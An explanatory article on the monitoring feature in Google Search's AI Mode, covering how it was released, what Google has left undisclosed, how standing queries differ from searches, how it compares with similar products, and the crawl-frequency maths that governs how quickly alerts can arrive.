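# Monitoring in Google's AI Mode: how it works, what is known about it and what it changes

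## What Google released, and to whom

Monitoring is a feature of AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in prose with links and accepts follow-up questions. A user tells AI Mode what to look for, such as a price drop or a new restaurant nearby. Search then keeps checking, and the Google app sends an alert when Search finds something. Each instruction is a monitoring task, and the text AI Mode writes to explain what it found is an update. Google announced the feature in May 2026 under the name "information agents", released it to its highest-paying subscribers in June, and began opening it to everyone on 28 September.

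### AI Mode and the Shopping Graph

AI Mode runs on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Google's help page describes a method called "query fan-out," in which AI Mode divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once across several data sources, and combines the results into a single answer. For example, AI Mode could handle a request for a folding camping chair that fits in a backpack and costs under $100 by searching separately for folded sizes, prices and reviews. The request is similar to one in Google's *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode*. The answer depends on how well the model interprets the search results, and Google warns on the help page that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context.

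For products, AI Mode also draws on the Shopping Graph, Google's database of product listings with prices and availability. In May 2025 Google said the database had more than 45 billion listings and that over 2 billion of them were updated every hour. If Google spread those updates evenly, it would refresh each listing about once a day. In practice, some listings probably change many times a day and others hardly ever.

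Google launched AI Mode itself in March 2025 for paying subscribers in the United States, opened it to all US users that May, and had extended it to more than 200 countries and territories by October, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Google expands Search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* (2026). A year after the general US launch, Google vice president Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that it had more than a billion monthly active users worldwide. Mohan also wrote that queries had more than doubled in every quarter since launch, which means more than sixteenfold growth over four quarters. These figures are Google's own and predate the release of monitoring, but they describe the audience it could eventually reach.

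### From the May announcement to the September release

Google presented information agents on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. They were the first of a planned group of "Search agents", programs that carry out a task for the user in the background. Google's *A new era for AI Search* said that an agent would check blogs, news sites and social posts, as well as Google's real-time finance, shopping and sports data, for changes related to the user's question. In one example, a flat hunter enters every requirement and is told when a matching listing appears. In another, a fan is told as soon as a favourite athlete announces a sneaker collaboration. Google also promised that updates would come "with the ability to take action", but did not say which actions.

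Google gave a little more detail about how the agent works in a post on X the same day. According to a summary by gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site, the agent breaks the question down, makes a plan, and works out which tools it needs and what conditions would count as a change. It later sends updates with links to the web. This is still one of the few public descriptions of the steps between the user's instruction and the alert. The first step resembles query fan-out, but the agent also sets a test for whether anything has changed, which an ordinary answer does not need.

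Setting up a task looked much like asking a question. The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* gave the example of a user who opens AI Mode in the Google app and asks to hear about nearby cinema tickets for a particular film. The app would then send push notifications.

The first release came on Friday 12 June, 24 days after the announcement. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, wrote on X that information agents were available to Google AI Ultra subscribers in all AI Mode languages and markets. He promised updates and links "the moment new info is available" and said that Google would expand access to more people during the summer (post reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Rolls Out Information Agents In AI Mode For A Fee*, 2026). *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (Li, 2026) explains that a user could start a task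 by including "keep me updated on" or "alert me when" in a prompt.

Ultra is the most expensive of Google's AI subscriptions, at $99.99 or $199.99 a month depending on the usage limits. Android Central's *Google’s new $100 AI plan* reported that Google had added the $100 version and cut the existing one from $250 to $200. Under the old prices, the first users of monitoring would have needed a $250 plan.

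The extension to Google AI Pro, the $19.99 plan, is harder to date. Pro subscribers were still waiting on 12 June, and on 28 September Stein wrote that both Ultra and Pro subscribers "have been using" the feature, so the extension happened sometime in those fifteen weeks. Google's monthly summaries, *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) and *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), do not include it among the changes to Search. That is only weak evidence about the date, since such summaries are selective and could easily omit a small change in eligibility.

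Stein announced in a post on 28 September that monitoring no longer required a subscription. Schwartz (2026) quoted the post that evening in *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All* and noted that the release was gradual, so some users would not see the feature at once. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* (Southern, 2026) also reported that the feature went to paid subscribers first and then to everyone.

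| Plan | US price per month | Start of access to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | 12 June 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Between 12 June and 28 September 2026 |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | From 28 September 2026 |
| No subscription | Free | From 28 September 2026 |

The June release covered fewer subscription tiers but more countries than Google had planned in May. Google had said that Pro and Ultra subscribers would get information agents at the same time in the summer, before other users. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* (2026) noted that the release covered only Ultra and that Stein gave no date for Pro. Google's pricing page had offered the feature to Pro subscribers in the United States, PPC Land reported, but Ultra subscribers received it in every AI Mode market on the first day.

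Google did not initially announce any plan for free access. In May it named only paying subscribers, and Search Engine Journal noted that Stein did not say in June whether free users would ever get the feature. They got it 108 days later. That general release came a few days after the northern summer ended, so whether Google kept its promise of a wider release "this summer" depends on the missing date of the Pro release.

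Monitoring is part of AI Mode, so its release to "everyone" is also limited to places where AI Mode operates. A version of Google's help page from before the September release does not list mainland China, Iran or France among them.

### What the September post describes

By September, Stein described the same feature as "info monitoring capabilities" rather than agents. The user tells AI Mode exactly what to look for, and Search will "continuously check" a range of sources. Schwartz quotes the list: sites, forums and social posts on the web, Google's real-time data sources, and a Shopping Graph of more than 60 billion products. Google did not mention forums among its examples in May, although "everything on the web" would have covered them. The Shopping Graph figure is a third higher than the 45 billion of May 2025, but the comparison is approximate because Google counted "product listings"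 then and Stein wrote of "products".

Some of these sources are much easier to check than others. A product listing has fields for price and availability, so a program can compare today's values with yesterday's. A forum thread has no such fields, so a person or a language model has to read it to find out whether a new post has the information the user asked for. Stein did not explain how Search combines the two kinds of source, or which it uses for a given task.

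Stein suggested three uses:

- new restaurants or pop-ups opening near the user
- local holiday activities for children
- products that come back into stock or fall in price

All three are more ordinary than the sneaker collaboration of May. The shopping task is the most clearly defined, because an item is either in stock or not. For restaurants, Search has to detect an opening that may first appear on a local blog or a social media account, and decide what counts as "near". The holiday task is the least clearly defined, because there is no single event to wait for and two parents who word the request the same way might want quite different alerts.

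The post also introduced suggested monitoring tasks, which appear while people are searching and let them start a task without writing an instruction. When a task finds something, the user gets an alert through the Google app. It is unclear from the announcement what happens for someone who uses Google only in a desktop browser. In May, Google promised that users would be able to "take action" from an update, but Stein's descriptions from June and September do not mention this.

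Later news about AI Mode has mostly concerned other features. In mid-November Google was testing a temporary thread, a kind of conversation that the Gemini app had offered for more than a year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Temporary Thread*). A week later Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, reported that Google was adding its Wallet app to Personal Intelligence, the option that lets AI Mode use information from a person's other Google services. Drive and the Gemini app were to follow. This could eventually matter for monitoring, because Google's demonstration prompt in June asked for news of "my favorite athletes", and Search would have to identify the athletes to act on it. Google has not said whether monitoring tasks use Personal Intelligence to do this.

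In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) concluded from the call that AI Mode, traditional Search and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries that appear with ordinary results) are becoming one product. If that is right, suggested tasks may reach people who never deliberately opened AI Mode.

### What Google has not disclosed

Google has described monitoring publicly only in a few paragraphs from May and some short posts on X. Most press reports repeat that material, so they add little independent confirmation. The pre-September version of the AI Mode help page explains how to ask questions by text, voice and image and how to delete past searches, but not how to use monitoring. Several basic facts about the feature therefore remain unknown.

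- Google has not given the checking interval, the time between two checks of the same source for the same task. "Continuously" and "around the clock" suggest frequent checks without committing Google to a number. Elsewhere it is more exact: Li noted that scheduled actions in the Gemini app run at most once a day, and those in Gemini Spark, Google's agent for online errands, every 15 minutes.

- There is no stated limit on how many tasks one person may run, or on how long a task lasts before it expires. Nor has Google said whether subscribers still get more than free users do. A difference would be in keeping with its other products, since the dearer Ultra plan allows 20 times as much use of the Gemini app as Pro, but Stein announced none for monitoring.

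- The number of people who use monitoring is unknown. The billion monthly users are users of AI Mode as a whole. If one in a hundred of them had a single task running, Search would be handling ten million tasks, and nothing Google has published shows whether the true figure is far above or far below that.

- Google has not explained how Search selects the sources for an update. Search Engine Journal raised this in June, and PPC Land added that Google had not specified how much weight its own structured data carries against pages on the open web. PPC Land also found no statement on whether advertising can appear in alerts.

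- It is not clear which model runs the tasks. Google has replaced the default model in AI Mode repeatedly, as PPC Land's *AI Mode* records, most recently with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of the I/O announcement. If monitoring uses the default, a task that runs for many months may begin under one model and continue under another, which could read the same instruction differently.

- Google has released no error rates. There is no figure for false alarms, which are alerts about things the user did not want to be told, or for missed events, which the user did want to hear about but which produced no alert. Missed events are the harder of the two to study from outside. A user who gets a false alarm can see it, whereas a user who gets no alert usually cannot tell whether Search missed something or there was nothing to find.

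## The standing query: how monitoring differs from searching

An ordinary search ends when the user gets an answer. If someone searches for new restaurants on Tuesday and one opens nearby on Thursday, they won't hear about it unless they search again. A monitoring task is still active on Thursday, and Search checks whatever has appeared since against the original request. A request that stays active like this is a standing query. Researchers were using standing queries in the early 1990s, long before language models, to pick out worthwhile messages from a growing flow of email and newsgroup posts.

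### Definition

A search engine collects documents in advance and runs each question against them once. With a standing query, the system keeps the question and checks each new document against it as it arrives.

A standing query consists of a condition, a start time and an end time. A search run at the start time returns every document already in the collection that meets the condition, while the standing query returns every matching document that arrives between the start and the end. The two sets of results do not overlap, so a user who wants to know about restaurants that opened last month and those that open next month needs both a search and a monitoring task.

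Nicholas Belkin and Bruce Croft compared search, which they called "retrieval", with "filtering" in *Information Filtering and Information Retrieval* (1992). Filtering meant selecting from a stream of incoming documents according to a lasting description of someone's interests. They concluded that the two are largely the same, because both compare a text with a description of what a person wants. A method that is good at one should therefore be good at the other. They differ mainly in that filtering serves lasting interests and its documents often lose their value if they arrive late. On this view, a model that can judge whether a page is relevant to a question can also judge whether it is relevant to a monitoring task, so Google could use the same way of judging relevance for both but had to store the monitoring request and keep testing it.

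The obvious way to do that is to repeat the search on a timer and discard anything the user has already seen, but for some requests the results then depend on when the timer goes off. Douglas Terry and three colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described this flaw in *Continuous Queries over Append-Only Databases* (1992). Suppose a user asks for messages that nobody has answered. A message arrives at 9:10 and gets a reply at 9:40. A system that searches every hour, on the hour, never finds it, while one that searches every 15 minutes does.

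Terry and colleagues proposed that a continuous query, their name for a standing query, should return everything the search would have returned if the system had run it at every instant. This makes the result exact and independent of the timer, but it can also expose a badly worded request. Every message is unanswered at the instant it arrives, so the query for unanswered messages now returns all of them. The user probably meant messages that had gone a day without a reply, and has to include that condition in the query.

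Their databases were "append-only", meaning that people added records but never altered them. Email works this way, but when a tent falls from $90 to $70, the shop usually edits the existing page instead of adding a new one. To cover monitoring in AI Mode, the definition has to count each changed version of a page as a new arrival. Some conditions also require two versions. A program can determine from today's listing that a tent is in stock, but to determine that it is back in stock, the program also needs a record from when the tent was sold out.

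Google has not disclosed whether it tests new material against stored requests, repeats whole searches, or does some of each. It may favour the first method, at least as a preliminary filter, because of cost. PPC Land pointed out that a model running continuously for millions of standing queries needs to be more economical than one that handles single sessions. If ten million tasks each ran a full AI Mode search every hour, that would be 240 million searches a day, and most would presumably find nothing new.

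The shift from searching to monitoring may feel smaller to users than it is technically. People often repeat a search days or weeks later, and some of them are presumably checking whether anything has changed. A monitoring task does this checking for them, but they then depend on Search's criteria for what counts as a change.

### The life of a monitoring task

A task begins when the user accepts a suggestion from Search or includes a phrase such as "keep me updated on" or "alert me when". Otherwise, Search gives a single ordinary answer to a question about cinema tickets.

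Google may be considering other ways to start a standing query. In *Google's Liz Reid Discusses Persistent Autonomous Search*, Montti (2026) contrasts the familiar "transactional" search with a "persistent" one and points to a recent patent with six ways to trigger a persistent search. Companies patent many methods they never use, so the patent is weak evidence about AI Mode.

It is unclear what happens right after the user submits the request. *How to use Google's new information agents* (2026) goes straight from the prompt to the notification, with no step in which AI Mode repeats the condition for the user to confirm. Such a step would be useful, because a misunderstanding at this point affects every later check. Google has a similar step in Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that carries out errands in a web browser. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini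 Apps*, Gemini may ask for more details before it draws up a plan, and the user can correct the plan before Gemini carries it out.

While the task runs, it appears among the active topics in the user's AI Mode history, where the user can change it or turn it off.

A monitoring task can continue after its first alert. Android Authority's *Google's AI Mode can now keep track of information for you* (2026) describes Google's sneaker demonstration, in which the user gets one notification when the basketball player A'ja Wilson announces a shoe and another when the shoe goes on sale. The user had asked for news of collaborations and "signature drops", which plausibly covers both events. However, someone who asks to hear when exam results come out has no use for the task afterwards, and Google has not said whether Search would close it.

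A user who changes a monitoring task may miss existing results that meet the new conditions. Suppose a flat hunter sets a limit of $1,500 a month and later raises it to $1,700. A flat listed last week at $1,600 was over the old limit and is within the new one, but it is no longer a new listing. If Search tests only new listings against the revised request, the flat hunter will never hear about it. Search could avoid this by running a fresh search after every change, but Google has not said that it does, so the user would be wise to run one.

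A task ends when the user turns it off, and deleting the conversation may end it too. For Gemini Spark, Google's errand-running agent, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* states that deleting a task's thread also deletes every schedule in it. AI Mode also keeps a monitoring task with the user's past conversations, so it would make sense for Google to apply the same rule there. Until Google confirms this, turning the task off before deleting the conversation is safer.

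### Similar products

Google Alerts, which dates from 2003, is the closest predecessor. A user enters search terms and Google sends an email when a new web result matches them. It is a standing query in the strict sense, and its condition is simple enough for the user to predict, but that simplicity is also its main weakness. An alert for "new restaurant Leeds" could easily miss a post that reads "our ramen bar starts serving in Headingley on Friday", because the post contains neither "restaurant" nor "Leeds". A language model can connect the two, but it can also make a mistaken connection, and the user will then find it harder to work out why the alert came. The Next Web observed that Google Alerts was never a mainstream hit and that most people still search only when they need something, so better matching may not be enough to change that habit.

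Google's Follow button, which the company began adding to Search in late 2023, requires even less input from the user. Someone who follows a topic sees more about it in the Google app's feed, but can't add a condition such as "only if the price falls below $70".

Other products run instructions on a schedule. The Gemini app does this with scheduled actions, and ChatGPT does it with scheduled tasks, which OpenAI launched in January 2025. ChatGPT carries out the instruction at the time the user sets, whether or not the user is online. These features can imitate monitoring if the instruction is to look for something new, but the report comes at the scheduled time rather than when the event happens.

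Gemini Spark, launched in May 2026 and now called Tasks, is the feature that overlaps most with monitoring in AI Mode. In October Google moved it to the Gemini app's home screen behind a button labelled "Task" and added a "Scheduled" list of current and past tasks, as Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*. On 17 November Google made it free in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*.

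A user could set a Spark task to start at a set time, when a particular email arrived, or when something happened in the news, finance, sport or local life. Google called the last option a "topic monitor". One example on its help page, from before the name change, is a request for details of any new food pop-up in the user's city. This is almost the same as the first use Robby Stein suggested for AI Mode in September, but Spark would also find a time in the user's calendar for a visit.

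Google was also more cautious about Spark than about AI Mode. It warned on the help page that Spark's monitors were "not ideal" for fast-moving data or urgent jobs, such as telling someone the moment tickets go on sale. Yet Google used cinema tickets as an example for AI Mode, and Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available". AI Mode may be faster. Li thought immediacy would be its main advantage "on paper" over Spark's 15-minute intervals, but Google hasn't published how often AI Mode checks, so nobody outside the company can confirm this. The 15-minute figure is also uncertain, because the shortest repeating schedule on Google's help page is hourly. It may be how often Spark checked for events.

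Spark also had limits that Google has not stated for monitoring in AI Mode. A user could have 50 active schedules, and no more than 15 tasks could run at once. Spark skipped any schedule that came due while 15 tasks were already running.

Since November, Tasks has been able to call businesses, book appointments and buy things. Woodward (2026), a vice president at Google Labs, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the new features would start in the United States. According to Steele, Woodward used Tasks when the engine warning light came on in his minivan, and Gemini called two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted his calendar. Gemini tells businesses that it is an AI, and they can refuse such calls. For purchases, the user can set a budget and must approve the release of payment details.

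In June 2025, the start-up Yutori launched Scouts, which has a similar purpose to monitoring in AI Mode. A user describes in ordinary language what to look for on the web, and Scouts reports by email. OpenAI's more ambitious Dots are personal agents that can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (Southern, 2026) notes that Dots and monitoring both keep working after the request but differ in their tasks, sources and controls.

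The table describes ChatGPT's scheduled tasks and Scouts as they were at launch.

| Product | What prompts a report | Where it looks | Timing | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in AI Mode | A change that fits the request | The web, Google's real-time data, Shopping Graph | "Continuously"; no interval given | Sends alerts and links |
| Google Alerts | A new web result that matches search terms | The web | As it happens, daily or weekly | Sends email |
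| Follow button | New material on a topic | The web | When Google shows it | None |
| Scheduled actions in Gemini | The clock | The web and connected apps | At most once a day | Mainly reports; some actions through Gemini Agent |
| Tasks in Gemini (formerly Spark) | The clock, an email or an event | The web, Gmail, Calendar, Drive | Hourly or longer by the clock; 15-minute intervals reported in June | Calls, books and buys, with approval for payments |
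| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The clock | The web and the model's own knowledge | At the time the user sets | Sends a report |
| Scouts | A finding that fits the request | The web | Repeated checks | Sends a report |
| Dots | A request, or the agent's own initiative | The web and connected accounts | Ongoing | Sends email and buys |

For someone who only wants to hear about a price or an opening, AI Mode's advantage is that it is free wherever it operates and does not need access to a mailbox or payment card. Tasks is better if the alert should lead straight to a booking, provided it is available in the user's country.

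### Requests that strain the definition

The definition assumes a condition that a system can test, but people do not always supply one. "Tell me when flights are cheap" is a realistic request, since *How to use Google's new information agents* includes flight prices among the feature's everyday uses. But it contains no price, so Search has to choose a rule. Suppose a return fare is usually $600 and drops to $480. A rule of "at least 20% below the usual fare" would produce an alert, but "under $450", which is also a reasonable reading of "cheap", would not.

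The request is also ambiguous about when to alert the user, because "are cheap" describes a state that can last. If the fare stays at $480 for ten days, the condition holds at every check, but most people would want to hear about it once, when the price falls. The request becomes a proper standing query only after somebody settles both points. If the model decides again at each check what "cheap" means, the user gets a series of separate judgments, and the standard may shift between them. In September, Stein advised telling AI Mode "exactly what to look for", which for flights would mean giving a price.

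"Tell me if the law changes" has the opposite problem, because too many events could satisfy it. Suppose a landlord asks about the rules on tenants' deposits. A legislator introduces a bill, the legislature passes it, and it takes effect some months later. A court may then interpret it unexpectedly. Each step produces new documents that fit the request. This is still a standing query, because the definition allows any number of matches, but the right number of alerts depends on why the user asked. A landlord who needs to update a contract may care only about the date the law takes effect, while a campaigner would want to know about the bill in time to oppose it.

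The law example also shows a limit of defining standing queries by documents. A solicitor's blog might publish a post today explaining a rule that has been in force since 2019. The page is new and relevant, and a filter from 1992 would have been right to return it, but the law has not changed. The landlord wants to know about events, and documents are only evidence of them. A monitoring task therefore has to infer from a page whether something has happened and when, which is harder than matching the page to a subject.

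A summary that arrives at a fixed time, whether or not there is any news, can be either a repeated search or a standing query. It is a standing query if the system selects only what is new since the last report. "Every morning, give me the five best-reviewed restaurants near me" is a repeated search, and could produce the same five names for a month. Google promotes Gemini's Tasks with a weekly task that monitors interior design internships in New Orleans and summarises the listings every Monday morning. If the summary contains only listings that have appeared since the previous Monday, the task is a standing query with delayed delivery. Google Alerts has long let users choose between emails as results appear and a daily or weekly digest, and this choice does not change the condition that results must meet.

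### Whether "agent" is the right word

By September, Google had stopped calling the feature an agent, and it did not explain why. It may only have preferred plainer wording, since it also replaced the name Spark with Tasks. Still, people disagree about whether a program that checks and reports, but does not buy or book anything, is an agent.

The case for calling the feature an agent rests on how it works. Google said in May that the program plans its own work and chooses its own tools. PPC Land emphasised that it must keep the context of the original request, interpret new content and judge whether that content satisfies the request. Google Alerts, which matches terms, does much less. The feature also fits the broad definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's computer science textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its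 environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Reading the web is a kind of perception, and sending a notification is an act. But the definition also covers thermostats and Google Alerts, so meeting it does not establish much.

Those who object to calling monitoring an "agent" can point to Google's other uses of the word. The company's help page for Gemini Agent describes a program that makes restaurant reservations, prepares orders and drafts replies to email. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or makes a purchase, and warns that a malicious web page could trick it into giving away private information. Google describes no comparable powers for monitoring. Even within Search, booking is a separate feature. A user can ask for a private karaoke room for six that serves food late, and Search gathers prices and links so the user can complete the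 booking with a provider.

A monitoring task that misreads a web page may send a false alarm, which wastes a little of the user's time, but a program with a payment card can buy the wrong thing because of the same error. Google advised Gemini Agent users not to schedule sensitive tasks, because they might be offline and unable to stop a mistake. Monitoring also runs while the user is away, but it leaves any purchase or booking to the user.

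On balance, "agent" is a defensible word for the machinery, but it misleads users about what they get. Someone who has read about Dots or Gemini's Tasks could reasonably expect an information agent to buy the sneakers, but it only sends a link. That could change if Google keeps its May promise about taking action from an update. Since July, AI Mode has been able to complete tasks through connected apps such as Instacart and Canva, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *You can now link your favorite apps to AI Mode*. If Google let a monitoring task use those connections when it found a match, "agent" would be much less misleading, and monitoring would need the spending limits and approvals that Tasks already has.

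## Detecting a change: how soon an alert can come

Before a user gets an alert, somebody must publish the news, Google must fetch the page or receive the data, Search must check it against the monitoring task, and the Google app must deliver the alert. Each step adds to the delay.

Suppose a shop gets new stock of a sold-out tent at 10:00 and updates its product page at 10:05. Google fetches the page at 12:40, Search checks the task at 12:50, and the alert reaches the user's phone at 12:51. The user hears about the new stock almost three hours late, and 2 hours 35 minutes of that delay is the wait for Google to fetch the page. If Search checked the task every minute, the alert would arrive less than ten minutes sooner.

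Google has no control over how soon a change is published online. A restaurant may open on a Thursday and first appear online in a local blog a week later. When Robby Stein promised updates "the moment new info is available", he presumably meant the moment it is published.

The last step usually takes seconds, but designers can choose to make it take much longer. A Google patent, *Autonomously providing search results post-facto, including in assistant context* (Wu, 2022), describes an assistant that keeps a question it cannot yet answer, such as a product's release date, and monitors for an answer. In the version covered by the patent's claims, the assistant waits until the user next talks to it about something else, replies to that, and then adds the answer to the old question. For someone who rarely uses the assistant, that could be days later. The patent also describes an ordinary phone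 notification, which is closer to what AI Mode does. Search Engine Journal reported that a continuation of the patent was published in February 2026, so Google has stayed interested in the idea, but there is no evidence that AI Mode uses it.

### Pages and feeds

Most websites do not tell Google when they change. Google has to send a program, called a crawler, to fetch each page again and compare it with the copy from the last visit, so an alert that depends on the page has to wait for the next visit. For a new page, the crawler must first discover that the page exists. According to Wu's patent, a search engine may fail to answer a question because the information does not exist yet, or because it exists but the search engine has not indexed it.

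With a feed, the source sends each new value to Google, as usually happens with scores and share prices. Alerts could plausibly come within seconds for the real-time finance, shopping and sports data that Google listed in May. But the delay depends on how often the source sends updates. If a shop sends Google an inventory file once a night, Google would learn about a restock sooner by checking the shop's page every hour.

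Air fares are probably another case of supplied data. In August 2026, AI Mode gained flight price tracking in more than 180 countries, with emails to users when fares change (Sood, 2026, *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*). The tracking covers more than 300 airlines and booking sites, and AI Mode asks the user to confirm the route, dates and filters before it starts (Komando, 2026, *Make Google’s AI watch airfare for you. Free*). Crawling 300 sites for every traveller would be very wasteful, so Google presumably uses the fare data it already holds for its flight search. The tracker was free a month before monitoring was, and it sends emails while monitoring sends app notifications, so it may well be a separate system that users also reach through AI Mode.

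How much a delay matters depends on the request. According to The Next Web, the uses Google was pitching in May included major swings in share prices, live sport, breaking news and traffic, as well as trends in housing and jobs. A traffic warning that comes an hour late is useless, while a report on the housing market could wait until the next day. Google could have a feed for most of the urgent uses, but breaking news appears mainly on web pages.

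Product listings are the only source with anything like a published refresh rate. Google reported in May 2025 that it made 2 billion updates an hour across 45 billion listings. That averages about one update a day for each listing, but some could be updated far more often than others. For example, Google could update 400 million popular listings every 15 minutes, which would take 1.6 billion updates an hour. That would leave 400 million updates an hour for the other 44.6 billion listings, which would wait more than four and a half days between updates on average.

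It is also unclear what counts as an update. Google may count every check of a listing, or only those that find a change in price or stock. In the second case, the figure measures how often shops change their listings, and Google may be checking far more often. At the old rate, updating each of the 60 billion products that Stein cited in September 2026 once would take 30 hours, though Google may have raised the rate as the database grew.

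### How often a stored copy is out of date

Stanford University kept a copy of 42 million web pages, which Google had used before it became a company. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000), Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford worked out what share of the time a stored page would be fresh, meaning that it matches the live page, under different schedules for revisiting pages.

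Suppose a page changes at random, at an average rate of r changes a day, and the crawler visits it at a fixed interval of I days. "At random" here means that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. (Statisticians call this a Poisson process and use it for things like customers arriving at a counter.) The chance that the page has not changed by time t after a visit is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. This starts at 1 and falls towards 0 until the next visit restores it. Averaging it over the whole interval gives the share of the time for which the copy is current:

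(1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

If a page changes once a day on average and the crawler visits once a day, rI is 1 and the copy is current only 63% of the time. Hourly visits raise this to 98%, and weekly visits lower it to 14%. Daily visits leave the copy out of date so often because the page can change at any time between them. If it changes an hour after a visit, the copy is out of date for the next 23 hours.

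By the same formula, more frequent visits also bring quickly diminishing returns. To keep a copy current 80% of the time, the crawler has to visit a little more than twice as often as the page changes. For 95%, the figure is nearly ten times as often, and for 99%, about fifty times.

Regular visits keep a crawler's copies of pages more up to date than irregular ones. Cho and Garcia-Molina compared three crawlers: one that visits pages in the same order every round, one that shuffles the order each round, and one that picks a page at random for every visit. If each page changes once a day and is visited once a day on average, their formulas show that 63%, 60% and 50% of the copies, respectively, are up to date at any given time on average.

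Surprisingly, when the number of visits is limited, giving more of them to pages that change more often can make the collection as a whole less fresh. A visit to a page that changes very often helps little because the copy soon goes out of date again. Suppose one page changes nine times a day and another once, and the crawler can make ten visits a day. If it divides them nine to one, each copy is current 63% of the time. If it visits each page five times, the first page's copy is current only 46% of the time, but the second's is current 91% of the time, and the average rises to about 69%.

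That result only partly applies to monitoring. Cho and Garcia-Molina wanted a collection that was accurate on average, but someone waiting for an apartment only needs the new listing, which may appear on one of the pages that change most often. Google could crawl pages more often when active tasks depend on them, which would bring alerts sooner for popular tasks than for obscure ones, but it has not said whether it does.

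Cho and Garcia-Molina tested their analysis on data from 270 websites over more than four months and reported that random change described real pages well. It is still an approximation, because people update websites mostly in working hours and some pages change on a schedule. If a shop restocks every morning at nine, a single daily check at five past nine would serve its customers very well. Crawlers can partly adapt by using earlier visits to estimate how often each page changes and adjusting the interval between checks, but this doesn't work for a new page, which has no history.

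### From an old copy to a late alert

If a change lasts, the next check will find it. When checks come at a regular interval I, the change is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of them, so the wait is I/2 on average and I at most. A price that drops and stays down takes an average of 30 minutes to find with hourly checks and 12 hours with daily ones. If the checks came at completely random times with the same average interval, the average wait would double to I.

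Short-lived changes are harder to detect because they may end before the next check. If a shop restocks a console and sells out again in 10 minutes, regular checks catch the restock only if one falls within those 10 minutes. When checks are more than 10 minutes apart, the chance of that is 10 minutes divided by the interval between checks.

| Time between checks | Average wait to find a lasting change | Chance of catching a 10-minute restock | Chance of catching a 2-hour restock |
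|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.7% | 8% |

Checking every hour instead of every 15 minutes only delays the alert for the user who wants the two-hour restock, but it removes most of the console buyer's chance of getting an alert at all. If the shop repeats the console restock on five separate days, hourly checks have about a 60% chance of catching at least one.

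The user also has to hear about the restock while there is still something to buy. If the alert takes four minutes to reach the user, the check must fall within the first six minutes of the restock. The chances of an alert arriving in time then drop to 40%, 10% and 0.4%, not counting the time the user takes to respond. The same problem affects the second half of Google's sneaker demonstration, which Android Authority described. The announcement of a shoe is still news an hour later, but a limited release could sell out in that time.

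All these figures assume that each check reads the live page or an up-to-date feed. If Search checks its own stored copy instead, the time between the crawler's visits matters more than the time between the checks. If the crawler visits every six hours and Search checks the task every 15 minutes, a lasting change takes an average of 3 hours and 7.5 minutes to find. The crawler has a less than 3% chance of seeing a 10-minute restock. If it does see one, the copy will show the console as in stock for the next six hours, and the user may get an alert about something that sold out long before.

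Later checks will not reveal a missed restock either, because once the console has sold out again, the page looks the same as it did at the previous check.

### The cost of checking

Checking more often would bring alerts sooner, but it takes a lot of computing when many people use the feature. In a hypothetical case with 100 million tasks, each checked every 15 minutes, Search would run 96 checks a day per task. That adds up to 9.6 billion checks a day, or about 111,000 every second. If each check used query fan-out and ran five searches, the total would be 48 billion searches a day.

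Nearly all of these checks would find nothing new. With a check every 15 minutes, someone waiting for new restaurants might get one alert a month, after 2,880 checks. Hourly checks would cut the work to a quarter but raise the average delay in detecting a lasting change from 7.5 minutes to 30.

The alternative is to store the requests and test each new document against them once, when it arrives. For products this is fairly simple. Search would file each task under the product it concerns, together with the user's condition, such as a price under $80. When a new price for the tent comes in, the system looks up who is waiting for that tent and compares the price only with their limits, which means 40 comparisons if 40 people are waiting and none if nobody is.

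A blog post is harder to match to a request, because it may describe what a user wants in different words. One common technique is to convert both the requests and the post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar. The system finds the few requests closest to the post, and a language model checks whether the post satisfies any of them. This avoids running the language model, which takes more computation than comparing embeddings, on millions of unrelated requests.

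This method may not reduce the number of operations. At 2 billion listing updates an hour, Search would do 48 billion lookups a day for products alone. But a lookup needs a tiny fraction of the computing that a search with a language model does, and one lookup serves everyone waiting for the same product. The method also removes most of the delay at the third step, since Search tests the request as soon as the document arrives. It doesn't shorten the delay at the second step. If the crawler comes every six hours, a stored request and a timed check both have to wait for its next visit.

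Stored matching handles some requests badly. If someone wants to know when most reviewers like a new phone, no single review satisfies that condition, so Search would have to keep a running tally or repeat a search from time to time. The first stage, which uses little compute, can also discard a document that the language model would have accepted, and Search then misses an event that a full search might have caught.

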